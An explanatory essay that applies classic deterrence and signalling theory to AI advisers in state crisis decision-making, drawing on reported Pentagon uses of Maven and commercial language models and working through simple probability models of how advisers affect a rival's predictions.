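# How AI advisers in one state affect a rival's ability to predict and deter it

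## Deterrence as a problem of prediction

Deterrence is the attempt to persuade a rival not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Much of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists were working out what purpose nuclear weapons could serve if nobody could sensibly use them. It assumes that human leaders on each side are trying to predict what human leaders on the other will do. An AI adviser, a system that analyses a crisis or recommends options to leaders who still make the decisions, complicates this because a rival can seldom see how much it influences them. Whether an adviser makes a state harder or easier to predict depends on what the rival is trying to predict.

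### What a deterred rival has predicted

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that deterrence is about intentions, whereas military planners traditionally look at an enemy's capabilities. He thought the hardest part was communicating one's own intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982/83), divided the rival's side of the calculation into beliefs about how much the punishment would hurt and how probable it is. Either belief can be wrong. Japan's leaders had no doubt that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war and a settlement that left Japan in control of East Asia. Hitler expected Britain and France to fight in September 1939 but doubted that they would go on once Poland had fallen. Both cases involved a wrong prediction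 about how long a government would keep fighting, which is harder to foresee than whether it will start.

Deterrence requires both a threat of punishment and reassurance, which means persuading a rival that it won't be attacked if it holds back. Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat of massive destruction deters only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy a rival that complies. "One more step and I shoot" must also imply "And if you stop I won't." A rival that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by waiting, and it may strike first to avoid losing its own weapons. To be deterred, a rival must therefore predict that it will be punished if it acts and left alone if it doesn't. Deterrence can fail when the rival doubts the promise, even if it believes the threat.

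Resolve is how far a state will go, and how much it will suffer, to avoid giving way. Credibility is how likely a rival thinks it is that the state will carry out a threat or promise. A state can have great resolve but little credibility, or the reverse if it bluffs well. Credibility depends partly on the situation, since a threat to fight over a major provocation is easier to believe than the same threat over an insult. It also depends on who makes the threat, though Jervis admitted that scholars knew remarkably little about this. It is unclear whether a reputation for firmness attaches to the decision-maker, the regime or the country, and how quickly it fades. An AI adviser makes these questions harder to answer, because several leaders could use the same software in turn, and one leader could switch software mid-term.

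Even a state that hides nothing can be hard to predict. In a 1968 research note, Jervis treated a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act in a wide range of future situations, and added that the state itself may not know how it would act.

### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis began when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an essay on signalling in the age of AI, cites military scholars for the point that President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go. He could not learn from missile numbers, flight times or photographs of launch sites what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would do when an American warship blocked a Soviet freighter.

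Khrushchev likewise had to predict Kennedy's response, and Kennedy tried to shape that prediction publicly. In his address of 22 October he said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union." Schelling noted that this conflicted with the strategy of controlled and flexible response that Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had set out less than six months earlier. A Soviet analyst would have predicted a controlled response from the published strategy but full retaliation from the speech. Schelling still thought the threat "not entirely incredible", because officials would have taken the president's words as policy, and that alone made a single nuclear explosion somewhat more likely to set off a full-scale war.

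Kennedy also sent the fleet to "quarantine" Cuba. The Soviets then had about forty-eight hours to tell their ships whether to seek a collision, so the next dangerous decision was theirs. The crisis was only partly a case of deterrence, because Washington wanted the missiles removed. Schelling used the term "compellence" for making a rival do something, rather than keeping it from starting. He thought assurances were harder to give in compellence, because the rival has to believe that one concession won't lead to a demand for another.

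### Signals, indices and costs

A government that would never fight can make the same speech as one that would. Snyder's 2000 profile *Robert Jervis* traces the standard treatment of this problem to Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action meant to tell a rival about a state's intentions or resolve, and sending one can take little effort or risk. An index is evidence that the rival believes is hard to fake, either because faking it would require too great a sacrifice or because it reflects a basic characteristic of the state.

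The anger of many American senators at Kennedy's restraint over Cuba looks like an index, because it embarrassed Kennedy and he would hardly have staged it. Schelling suggested that it may have helped convince the Soviets that there were political limits to the president's patience. An AI adviser might also be an index, since it is part of how a state reaches decisions, but only for a rival that has some way to examine it.

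Cost is the other way to make a signal believable. James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds:

- A leader ties hands by creating a cost that falls due only on backing down. The usual example is a public threat, after which voters or other domestic audiences will punish a retreat.
- A leader sinks costs by paying in advance, for instance by mobilising troops, whatever happens next.

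Spending money on a signal is persuasive because a state that cared little would have kept the money, but money already spent does not alter the later choice between fighting and backing down. A public threat does alter that choice, because it makes backing down worse for the leader. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying hands, even though being able to do so creates a greater risk of war. He conceded that this logic against bluffing does not seem to hold in every historical case. Branislav Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) gives one reason to doubt it. Mobilisation sinks costs and ties hands at once, because it also raises the chance of winning, and bluffing is possible again in his model. By that reasoning, Kennedy's address tied his hands, and his use of the fleet partly tied his hands and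 partly sank costs.

Schelling described a physical version of tying hands, in which an army burns the bridge behind it so that an advancing enemy must face an opponent that cannot retreat. He thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw an option that the government had neglected to close off to itself.

A rival can predict a state's behaviour only if it looks at the right things. Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests influence which indicators observers find credible, and she expects a state's political leaders and its intelligence agencies to differ in which ones they trust. Jervis found that senders make errors too, because statesmen tend to think their own intentions are clear, especially when those intentions are not expansionist, and so rarely try to see their actions as the adversary does.

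### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat to answer minor aggression with general nuclear war is hard to believe, because a leader seems unlikely to choose such a war deliberately. Schelling proposed a threat that does not depend on anyone making that choice, of the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The threatening state takes a step, such as fighting a limited war, that raises the chance of general war through accident, false alarm or misjudgement. The rival can lower that chance by stopping its aggression.

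A threat that only risks war is appealing because a state can carry it out and still probably avoid war. If the threatened step creates a one-in-twenty risk of all-out war and the rival goes ahead regardless, the threatening state still has a 19-in-20 chance of avoiding one. If it had threatened certain war, it would have to start one or lose its credibility. If it takes the step and no war follows, the threat remains credible, just as surviving one turn of Russian roulette doesn't prove that the game is safe.

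Jervis gives a possible example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. The US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation, which probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

The sources of chance that Schelling lists include "imperfection in the machinery of decision" and processes that nobody entirely understands, and an AI adviser could supply either. James Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, applies the theory to AI and concludes that the risks rule out any likely bargaining benefit, though he describes his argument as mostly deductive because evidence on nuclear escalation is lacking. Schelling's mechanism also requires the danger to rise when the rival presses and fall when it relaxes. If an adviser makes a leader erratic whatever the rival does, the rival cannot reduce the danger by stopping.

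### Advice and automated launch

In 1959 Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks to hold Berlin. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he said, and his colleagues around the table chorused the last word. Schelling, who retells the scene, supposed that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington then. Khrushchev was claiming to have an automated launch system, one that would fire weapons under set conditions without a further human decision. The Soviet Union later built an automated retaliatory system, which Western writers call the Dead Hand.

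Automating a nuclear launch is an extreme way for a state to tie its hands. Johnson describes the argument for it as being that the rival knows what would trigger a launch and cannot hope that a human will lose their nerve. The argument against it is that nobody can stop the system once it is running, so a spoofed sensor or a cyber attack could start a war that no one wanted. He reports that nuclear-armed states currently agree that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit.

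A leader with an AI adviser can follow its advice, ignore it or ask again, so a state that installs one has made no commitment and its rival has learned little about what the leader will do. In practice, the distinction between an adviser and an automated system can become unclear. Johnson lists reasons why people defer to machines: they take the output for hard science, assume the system works at speeds and complexities beyond them, or fear that it will outsmart them. A leader who always deferred would behave much like an automated launch system while keeping the formal power to refuse, and outsiders would find it difficult to tell such a leader from one who barely looked at the advice.

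CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a report on crisis wargames that the Washington think tank ran in 2023, likewise treats AI as a support to human decisions. It sorts a military's information network into layers for sensing, processing, communicating, deciding and acting. For someone trying to predict a leader, the more useful division is by the point at which advice enters the decision:

- Warning: the system reports that something has changed, such as new launch sites or an unusual alert. An error here has leaders reacting to an event that never happened, or missing one that did.
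- Interpretation of the rival: the system estimates what the other side intends. Kennedy's question about how far Moscow would go belongs here.
- Generation of options: the system drafts possible responses. Kennedy could not have picked a quarantine that nobody had put in front of him.
- Recommendation: the system ranks the options or argues for one.

An AI adviser that only gives warnings leaves the choice of response to the leader and staff. One that interprets the rival's behavior can undermine the rival's attempts at reassurance, because a conciliatory message has no effect if the system labels it a trick.

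### Two claims about AI advisers

Some analysts claim that opaque AI advisers weaken signalling and deterrence. An adviser is opaque when outsiders, and often its users, cannot tell why it gave its advice. Just Security argues that technology meant to reduce uncertainty in war could leave states less able to send and discern signals. Johnson expects time pressure to filter out subtle signals, especially those that combine resolve with a willingness to hold fire for now. On this view, an opaque adviser reduces a state's legibility, which is how well a rival can infer from available evidence what the state will do and why.

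Documented AI policies, on the other hand, could make a state's behaviour more predictable. A state might publish what its systems may do, who can overrule them and which decisions they never touch. Schelling wanted something similar before such software existed, a sequence of threatened responses that would not be "wholly a matter of guessing a president's temper." Just Security, though worried about AI, also urges officials to decide which tasks belong to humans and which to machines, and to tell allies and adversaries. But leaders depart from documents, as Kennedy did from McNamara's strategy. CSIS argues that algorithms that reduce uncertainty are likely to support deterrence, but this concerns how well a state sees its rival, which is separate from whether the rival sees that state any better.

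Both claims become harder to judge when each side has an AI adviser. CSIS asks what the Cuban missile crisis would look like at machine speed. If Kennedy and Khrushchev had each relied on such a system, Khrushchev would have received Kennedy's address along with a Soviet system's interpretation of it, and Kennedy would have received the reply with an American system's interpretation. Each leader would then have had to predict how the other's system would interpret his last move, what it would advise, and how the other leader would respond.

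## Finding out where a state uses AI advice

To predict what another state's AI system would advise, an analyst first has to establish whether the state has one, where its output enters the decision and how far leaders rely on it. An analyst in Beijing probably has more public evidence to work with than one in Washington, because American officials name their systems, quote user numbers at conferences and answer reporters' questions, while much less is public about China and Russia. Pranay Vaddi, formerly senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI* that the way AI is entering each country's military is "obviously a well-kept secret."

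An analyst can treat a use of AI advice as confirmed when a named official or an official document describes it. A report based on unnamed sources is weaker evidence, and an inference from contracts or from what the technology could do is speculation until other evidence supports it.

### From the sensors to the leader

American early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches automatically, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes two efforts to bring AI into this work. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile, so operators would see fewer false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data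 and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither announcement shows that operators rely on the software today.

The clearest confirmed case, the Maven Smart System, comes later in the chain. It is a software platform developed by Palantir and owned by the US government. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes Maven as a single interface for sensor and intelligence feeds, in which users identify targets, weigh response options and follow the results. The Joint Staff and the regional commands use it. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defence, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation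 Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in late February.

Those figures show heavy use of Maven in targeting, which mostly happens after the decision to fight. They give little evidence about whether Maven influenced that decision, which matters more for deterrence.

Officials have also confirmed that language models played a part in the campaign. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that US forces were using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in Iran in March, when Stanley said it would take more than a month to start moving away from them. It is less certain what the models did there. Unnamed sources in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, said that analysts used Maven to organise satellite images and drone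 footage, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models for jobs such as identifying possible targets. One source, who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven, said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command.

A rival should care more about the briefs than the target lists, because a busy leader may read nothing else. But the claim about the briefs comes from one anonymous person, and it doesn't establish how senior the readers were or how much of the text a model wrote.

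GenAI.mil, the defence department's general chatbot platform, has far more users than Maven, with more than 2 million in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The department has added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini on the platform (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). GenAI.mil is unclassified (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so staff are unlikely to use it for war plans, but they could use it for routine papers that are later used in a crisis. In September 2025 the retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that chatbots used well outside the nuclear system could influence assessments that ended up shaping nuclear decisions, sometimes without anyone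 saying so.

The United States is modernising its nuclear command and control, the procedures and equipment through which the president receives warning, decides and gives orders. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, mentioned this work and the integration of AI in the same speech. But he was listing Pentagon programmes, which doesn't establish that AI is going into nuclear command and control. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, was more direct in March 2025, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making."

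As of September 2025, Shanahan had found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought AI would almost certainly enter them indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary networks and sensors feed into them or could do so. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* infers from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is already entering nuclear-related systems. That inference is plausible but speculative.

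For China and Russia, the same exercise leaves most stages unknown. China joined the United States in 2024 in a short statement on human control of nuclear use, but it covers only the final decision, not what may inform it. The best-known Russian system, the Dead Hand (now called Perimeter), concerns launch rather than advice, so it is a poor guide to whether Russian staffs use AI to interpret a rival or draft options. Recording these stages as empty would be a mistake, because outsiders cannot distinguish a government that hides its systems from one that has none. In all three countries, we can only speculate about whether the leaders themselves consult AI in a crisis.

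### Why software is harder to observe than missiles

A state's use of an AI adviser is harder to see from the air than a missile deployment. American aircraft could photograph the launch sites that Soviet missiles in Cuba needed. An AI adviser is software that can run on servers also used for payroll, and the building looks the same when staff start using the adviser in a crisis.

A rival can see some signs of a state's computing capacity. Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and he wants Congress to fund government-owned ones under the "AI Arsenal" programme. A rival could roughly estimate the department's computing capacity from the budget request and photographs of the buildings, but could not tell from these what the computing was for.

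The pace of a state's operations is another sign that it uses AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claims in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. He sells the software, so his figures should be treated with caution. The strikes themselves, about 340 a day over those 38 days, would be hard to fake, so they are something like what Jervis calls an index. But a rival can collect this evidence only once a war has started, and it concerns only targeting.

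A state can also change its software without outsiders noticing. This was true even of the Pentagon's unusually public break with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a six-month deadline for phasing out its products. In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved "months ago". Later that month, according to the BBC's sources, the department was still using Anthropic's Claude in operations against Iran, and several of them described it as embedded in Maven. The Pentagon then announced that it had stopped using Claude. A rival that followed these reports would have known which models were candidates, but could not have been sure which one Maven was using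 in a given week.

The episode also shows that a state can't always replace its software quickly. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play" once they are part of a larger system. Smaller changes are much easier. A supplier can issue a new version of the same model, or an administrator can rewrite its instructions, and the advice may change without a contract or announcement to show when.

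Reliance is even harder to observe, because formal rules describe what staff should do, which may differ from what they do. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) summarises an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were incomplete, and the council meant to coordinate them had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. Anyone who had read only the plan would have expected much closer supervision.

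Some important rules about using AI are unwritten. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the official's office unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another, interviewed for the same article, complained that government systems were so restricted that work that took four hours on them took 20 minutes at home with Claude. A rival that met only one of these officials would misjudge how their government uses AI.

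People close to an AI system can disagree about how much it mattered, even after a disaster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg reported that staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes this and thinks human error is likely, though he defers to a final report that has not yet appeared. In June the head of Anthropic said he didn't know whether Claude had been involved. If the supplier doesn't know, a foreign intelligence service has little chance of measuring how much of a decision follows the AI's advice rather than the leader's own judgement.

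### Questioning the same model

Commercial models are a partial exception to this. Sankar says the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. A rival can buy access to the commercial services, perhaps through a front company. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the parameters set during training, so a rival can download these models and run them on its own machines without the developers seeing its questions.

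The rival could then write a briefing on a crisis as the other side would see it, ask for a recommendation, and repeat the request many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Next it could change one detail, such as a partial withdrawal of its own troops, and check whether the recommendations soften. If they barely change, the rival would have reason to suspect that a quiet withdrawal would have little effect on the advice from a system built on that model, and it might choose a more obvious gesture.

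The rival's test results would look more precise than they are. Suppose the model recommends escalation in 70 of 100 runs. The margin of error from sampling is about nine percentage points, and 10,000 runs would cut it to under one point. But more runs would not reduce any error caused by differences between the model the rival tested and the one the other state uses.

The most obvious possible cause of such a difference is classified data. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. A rival can't reproduce that input, and stealing part of it might not help much. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives a hypothetical case in which an AI system with access to maintenance,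 supply, readiness and deployment records could infer which units will struggle over the next 60 days, even though no single document contained the answer.

Outsiders also can't see the instructions an operator gives a model, which might tell it to argue for restraint, assume the worst of the rival, or rank options by speed. The state may have fine-tuned the model too, which means training it further on the state's own material and so changing its weights. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as government-tuned, and Mazol's complaint about secure computing implies that the department also wants to train models on classified data. If the model is open-weight, a rival could fine-tune its own copy on published doctrine to get some idea of how easily the advice shifts, but it would still be guessing at the state's training material.

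Safeguards may differ as well. The Pentagon insisted that suppliers allow "all lawful purposes", so a refusal from the public version of a model is weak evidence that the military version would refuse. The rival also wouldn't know which model a given office preferred. Michael said that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. If a rival tested all the candidates and they gave similar advice, it would have fairly solid evidence about the advice the office received, but otherwise it would have a range of possible advice and no good way to narrow it.

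### A checklist of indicators

An analyst must usually combine several kinds of evidence. Official notices are the easiest to find and often the least revealing. The Marine Corps, for instance, announced a licence that gave all its commands access to Maven from 1 October. It had already replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A rival can conclude that Marine situation reports now pass through Maven, but not that a model has interpreted any of them.

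| Indicator | What a rival can learn from it | How much it tells about advice to leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, contracts and user counts | Which organisations have a system, and on what scale | Little |
| New data centres and budget requests | Capacity to run or train models on secret data | Little |
| Published rules | What staff may and may not do | Little without evidence of practice |
| Pace of military operations | Whether software is speeding up planning and targeting | Some, but mostly after fighting starts |
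| Named officials' remarks about a particular model | Which model to test | Some, though it goes out of date within months |
| Tests of the same commercial or open-weight model | Tendencies the military version may share | Some, more if all the candidate models agree |
| Public audits | Gaps between rules and practice | Some; governments have little reason to fake embarrassing findings |
| Accounts from insiders | Which documents AI helps write, and who reads them | Potentially the most, but hard to check |

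## Calculating what an adviser changes for a rival

A rival that works through indicators like these will usually end up with a range of advice that the other state's system might give. A small model helps show when the width of that range matters. Its figures are illustrative, chosen to be easy to work with and not taken from a real crisis. In the model, one state wants to deter one rival, which can either act, say by seizing an island, or hold back.

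### When the rival holds back

The choice depends on four quantities:

- G is what the rival gains if it acts and the state does nothing.
- L is what the rival loses if the state strikes it.
- p is the chance that the state punishes the rival if it acts.
- q is the chance that the state attacks the rival even though it holds back.

If the rival acts, it gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so acting is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Holding back is worth −qL. The rival therefore holds back if −qL is at least (1 − p)G − pL, which is true when p is at least (G + qL) / (G + L).

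If G is 1, L is 1.5 and q is 0.05, the threshold is 1.075 / 2.5, or 0.43. The state can deter this rival even if the state would probably not carry out its threat, because the rival has more to lose than to gain.

Threats work by raising p and assurances by lowering q. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) finds that threats are widely useful, whereas assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. Similarly, a perfect assurance here would lower the threshold only from 0.43 to 0.40, which makes no difference to a rival that already estimates p at 0.5.

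There is some evidence that people judge the credibility of threats and assurances separately. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis in which China demanded sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. Some respondents read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept the deal were about 13% less willing to resist, though they found its threat about as credible as the others did. Chinese military superiority made the threat more credible and the assurance less credible, but the effect on the assurance was about half as large. The respondents were members of the public rather than officials, and the scenario involved compellence (a demand for a concession) rather than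 deterrence.

### Giving the adviser a share of the decision

Adviser weight is the share of a decision that follows the AI's advice rather than the leader's own judgement. No real decision divides exactly this way, but assuming it does makes it possible to calculate p. With a weight of 0.3, p is 0.7 times the chance that the leader alone would punish, plus 0.3 times the chance that the adviser would recommend punishment.

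Suppose the rival knows that the leader alone would punish with probability 0.5, but knows only that the adviser's inclination to punish is between 0.1 and 0.9. Then p is between 0.38 and 0.62.

| Adviser the rival expects | Adviser's inclination to punish | Resulting p | Holds back if q = 0.05 (threshold 0.43)? | Holds back if q = 0.2 (threshold 0.52)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 0.1 | 0.38 | No | No |
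| Middling | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Aggressive | 0.9 | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |

When q is 0.05, a rival that expects the middle value is still deterred. Deterrence fails only if the rival expects the adviser to recommend punishment less than about 27% of the time.

Not knowing the adviser's inclination makes no difference by itself. If the rival thinks every value between 0.1 and 0.9 is equally likely, its best estimate of p is 0.5, the same as if it knew the adviser was middling. Widening the range to 0 to 1 wouldn't change that, because the value of acting falls linearly as p rises, so only the average matters. But a rival that dislikes unknown odds might plan for the worst case, a p of 0.62, and be even less willing to act.

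The rival may pick the low end of the range. A government that already wants the island has a motive to believe that the other side's software is cautious, and if the range is wide, its evidence won't rule that out. If it acts on a p of 0.38 when the true figure is 0.5, it loses 0.25 on average, compared with 0.075 for holding back. Both sides would then be in a conflict that a better estimate would have prevented.

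The adviser's weight matters as much as its inclination. In this example, even the most timid adviser brings p below 0.43 only if its weight exceeds 0.175. If a rival could establish that leaders follow the system in fewer than about one decision in six, it would not need to know what the system recommends. This is one reason evidence about how much leaders rely on the system can be more useful to an analyst than tests of the model.

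### Fear of being attacked anyway

If q rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the threshold for p rises to 0.52, so the middle value of 0.5 no longer deters. It stops deterring once q passes about 0.17. The rival then sees more than a one-in-six chance of being attacked whatever it does, so it has too little to gain from waiting, even though the threat is as credible as before.

An adviser would have to recommend unprovoked attacks often to raise q that far on purpose. If the leader alone would attack a restrained rival with probability 0.05, an adviser with a weight of 0.3 would have to recommend an unprovoked attack in 55% of crises to bring q to 0.2. A rival would need strong evidence to believe that any system would do this.

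Mistakes are a more plausible route. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, in which a state escalates without intending to, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without knowing that it has crossed the other side's red line. An adviser that works on warning could cause something close to either by reporting a launch that never happened or treating a routine exercise as the start of an attack. For the rival, a strike caused by such an error counts towards q just as a planned one does. Experiments can measure how much people think AI raises this risk.

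Suppose an adviser makes a state more aggressive across the board, adding 0.1 to both p and q, so that p is 0.6 and q is 0.15. The threshold rises only to 0.49, which leaves the rival with more reason to hold back than before. The rival already risked being struck if it acted, and now it has less chance of keeping the island.

That result assumes that a strike does the rival the same harm whether or not it has moved first. This is often wrong, because a surprise attack might destroy weapons the rival was counting on. If the rival loses 3 instead of 1.5 when it is attacked while holding back, the threshold at a q of 0.2 is 0.64, and even the aggressive adviser's 0.62 falls short. Adding 0.1 to both chances would now make deterrence harder, because it would increase the pressure on the rival to move before it is attacked. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines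 strategic stability as the absence of such pressure, so that neither side in a crisis feels it must strike first if both want to avoid war.

The state can try to lower q by signalling that it would hold back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses Fearon's signalling game to model this. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. It chooses a signal, and the other state then decides whether to start a preventive war. The game models a race to build powerful AI and includes no adviser, but a rival facing a state with an adviser has a similar problem. It has to estimate the state's restraint from its signals, and an adviser can make any signal harder to interpret.

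### How a signal loses information

Suppose resolved leaders mobilise their forces in 80% of crises and irresolute ones in 20%, and an observer starts out 50% confident that a given leader is resolved. In 200 crises, half with each kind of leader, resolved leaders would mobilise in 80 and irresolute ones in 20. An observer who sees mobilisation should therefore become 80% confident that the leader is resolved.

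Now suppose 30% of decisions follow an adviser that recommends mobilising half the time, whatever the leader's resolve. Resolved leaders mobilise in 71 of their 100 crises (56 on their own judgement and 15 on the adviser's recommendation), and irresolute leaders mobilise in 29. The observer is then right only 71% of the time.

| What the observer knows | Mobilisations per 100 resolved leaders | Mobilisations per 100 irresolute leaders | Belief that the leader is resolved, after mobilisation |
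|---|---|---|---|
| The leader has no adviser | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| There is an adviser, but not what it recommended | 71 | 29 | 71% |
| The adviser recommended against mobilising | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| The adviser recommended mobilising | 86 | 44 | 66% |

If the observer learns that the adviser recommended against mobilising, the figure returns to 80%, because the mobilisation must have been the leader's own decision. If it learns that the adviser recommended mobilising, the figure falls to 66%, because some irresolute leaders will have followed the advice. Knowing more about the advice can therefore make the observer less sure that the leader is resolute.

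The observer also learns less from a failure to mobilise. Without an adviser, the failure would lower the observer's estimate of resolve to 20%, but with one the estimate falls only to 29%.

A gap of nine percentage points can change whether the rival acts. Suppose that a resolved leader would punish with probability 0.8 and an irresolute one with probability 0.2, and that the island is worth 2.5 to the rival instead of 1. With q back at 0.05 and L at 1.5, the threshold is 0.64. An undiluted mobilisation raises the rival's estimate of p to 0.68, so the rival holds back. A diluted one raises it only to 0.63, so the rival acts. For simplicity, this calculation assumes the adviser plays no part in the later decision to punish.

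The adviser dilutes the signal here because its advice is unrelated to the leader's resolve. A system whose advice reflected how much its government cared about the island might recommend mobilising in 90% of crises with resolved leaders and 10% of crises with unresolved ones. The observer would then reach 83%, slightly better than with no adviser. It is unknown whether real systems follow their leaders' priorities that closely, and a rival would have trouble checking.

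How much an AI adviser weakens a signal also depends on whether the signal works by sinking costs or tying hands. Sunk costs are weaker evidence of resolve if the leader approved the system's recommendation without weighing the expense. Tying hands holds up better, because a leader who has mobilised publicly is still penalised for backing down, no matter whose idea the mobilisation was. The rival may learn little about how resolved the leader was beforehand, but it can still expect a firmer response from then on.

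### Private information and optimism

In these examples, uncertainty about the adviser weakens deterrence when the rival is optimistic about it, when the adviser makes the state's signals less informative, or when the rival fears an attack whatever it does. The state could tell the rival what its system would advise, so it isn't obvious why the two governments would let this happen. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks the same question about war in general.

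He begins with two parties who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, and both do better with any split that gives each more than that. The costs of war likewise leave room for a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

If both sides are too confident, there is no room for a deal. When each is certain it will win, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. When each puts its chances at 70%, each values the fight at $50, and only an even split is left. The historian Geoffrey Blainey blamed such mutual optimism on moods that "cannot be grounded in fact". Fearon looks for a rational source and finds only private information. Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they keep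 disagreeing, at least one side knows something the other doesn't.

Leaders could in principle remove the disagreement by sharing what they know, but in Fearon's account each has reasons to misrepresent it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia would have given the same warning even if it had no intention of fighting.

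Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japanese forces.

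An AI adviser gives a state another piece of private information, which is whether the adviser is firm or timid. Either way, the state wants its rival to think the adviser is firm and will announce that it is. The rival therefore learns nothing from the announcement. A claim that the leader mobilised against the system's advice would restore the observer's estimate to 80% if it were believable, but any government that had mobilised would want its rival to believe this, so the claim is uninformative too.

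If nobody, including the state's own officials, can tell what the system would recommend in a crisis, both governments are equally ignorant, which gives rational leaders no reason to reach different estimates. In practice the state will know more, since its staff can question the system as often as they like with the real data and instructions. But it won't know everything, so even an honest disclosure might be wrong. Two governments could also draw different conclusions from the same test results. Fearon would class this as bounded rationality rather than private information. He thinks it happens too, but his theory doesn't try to explain it.

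### What the model leaves out

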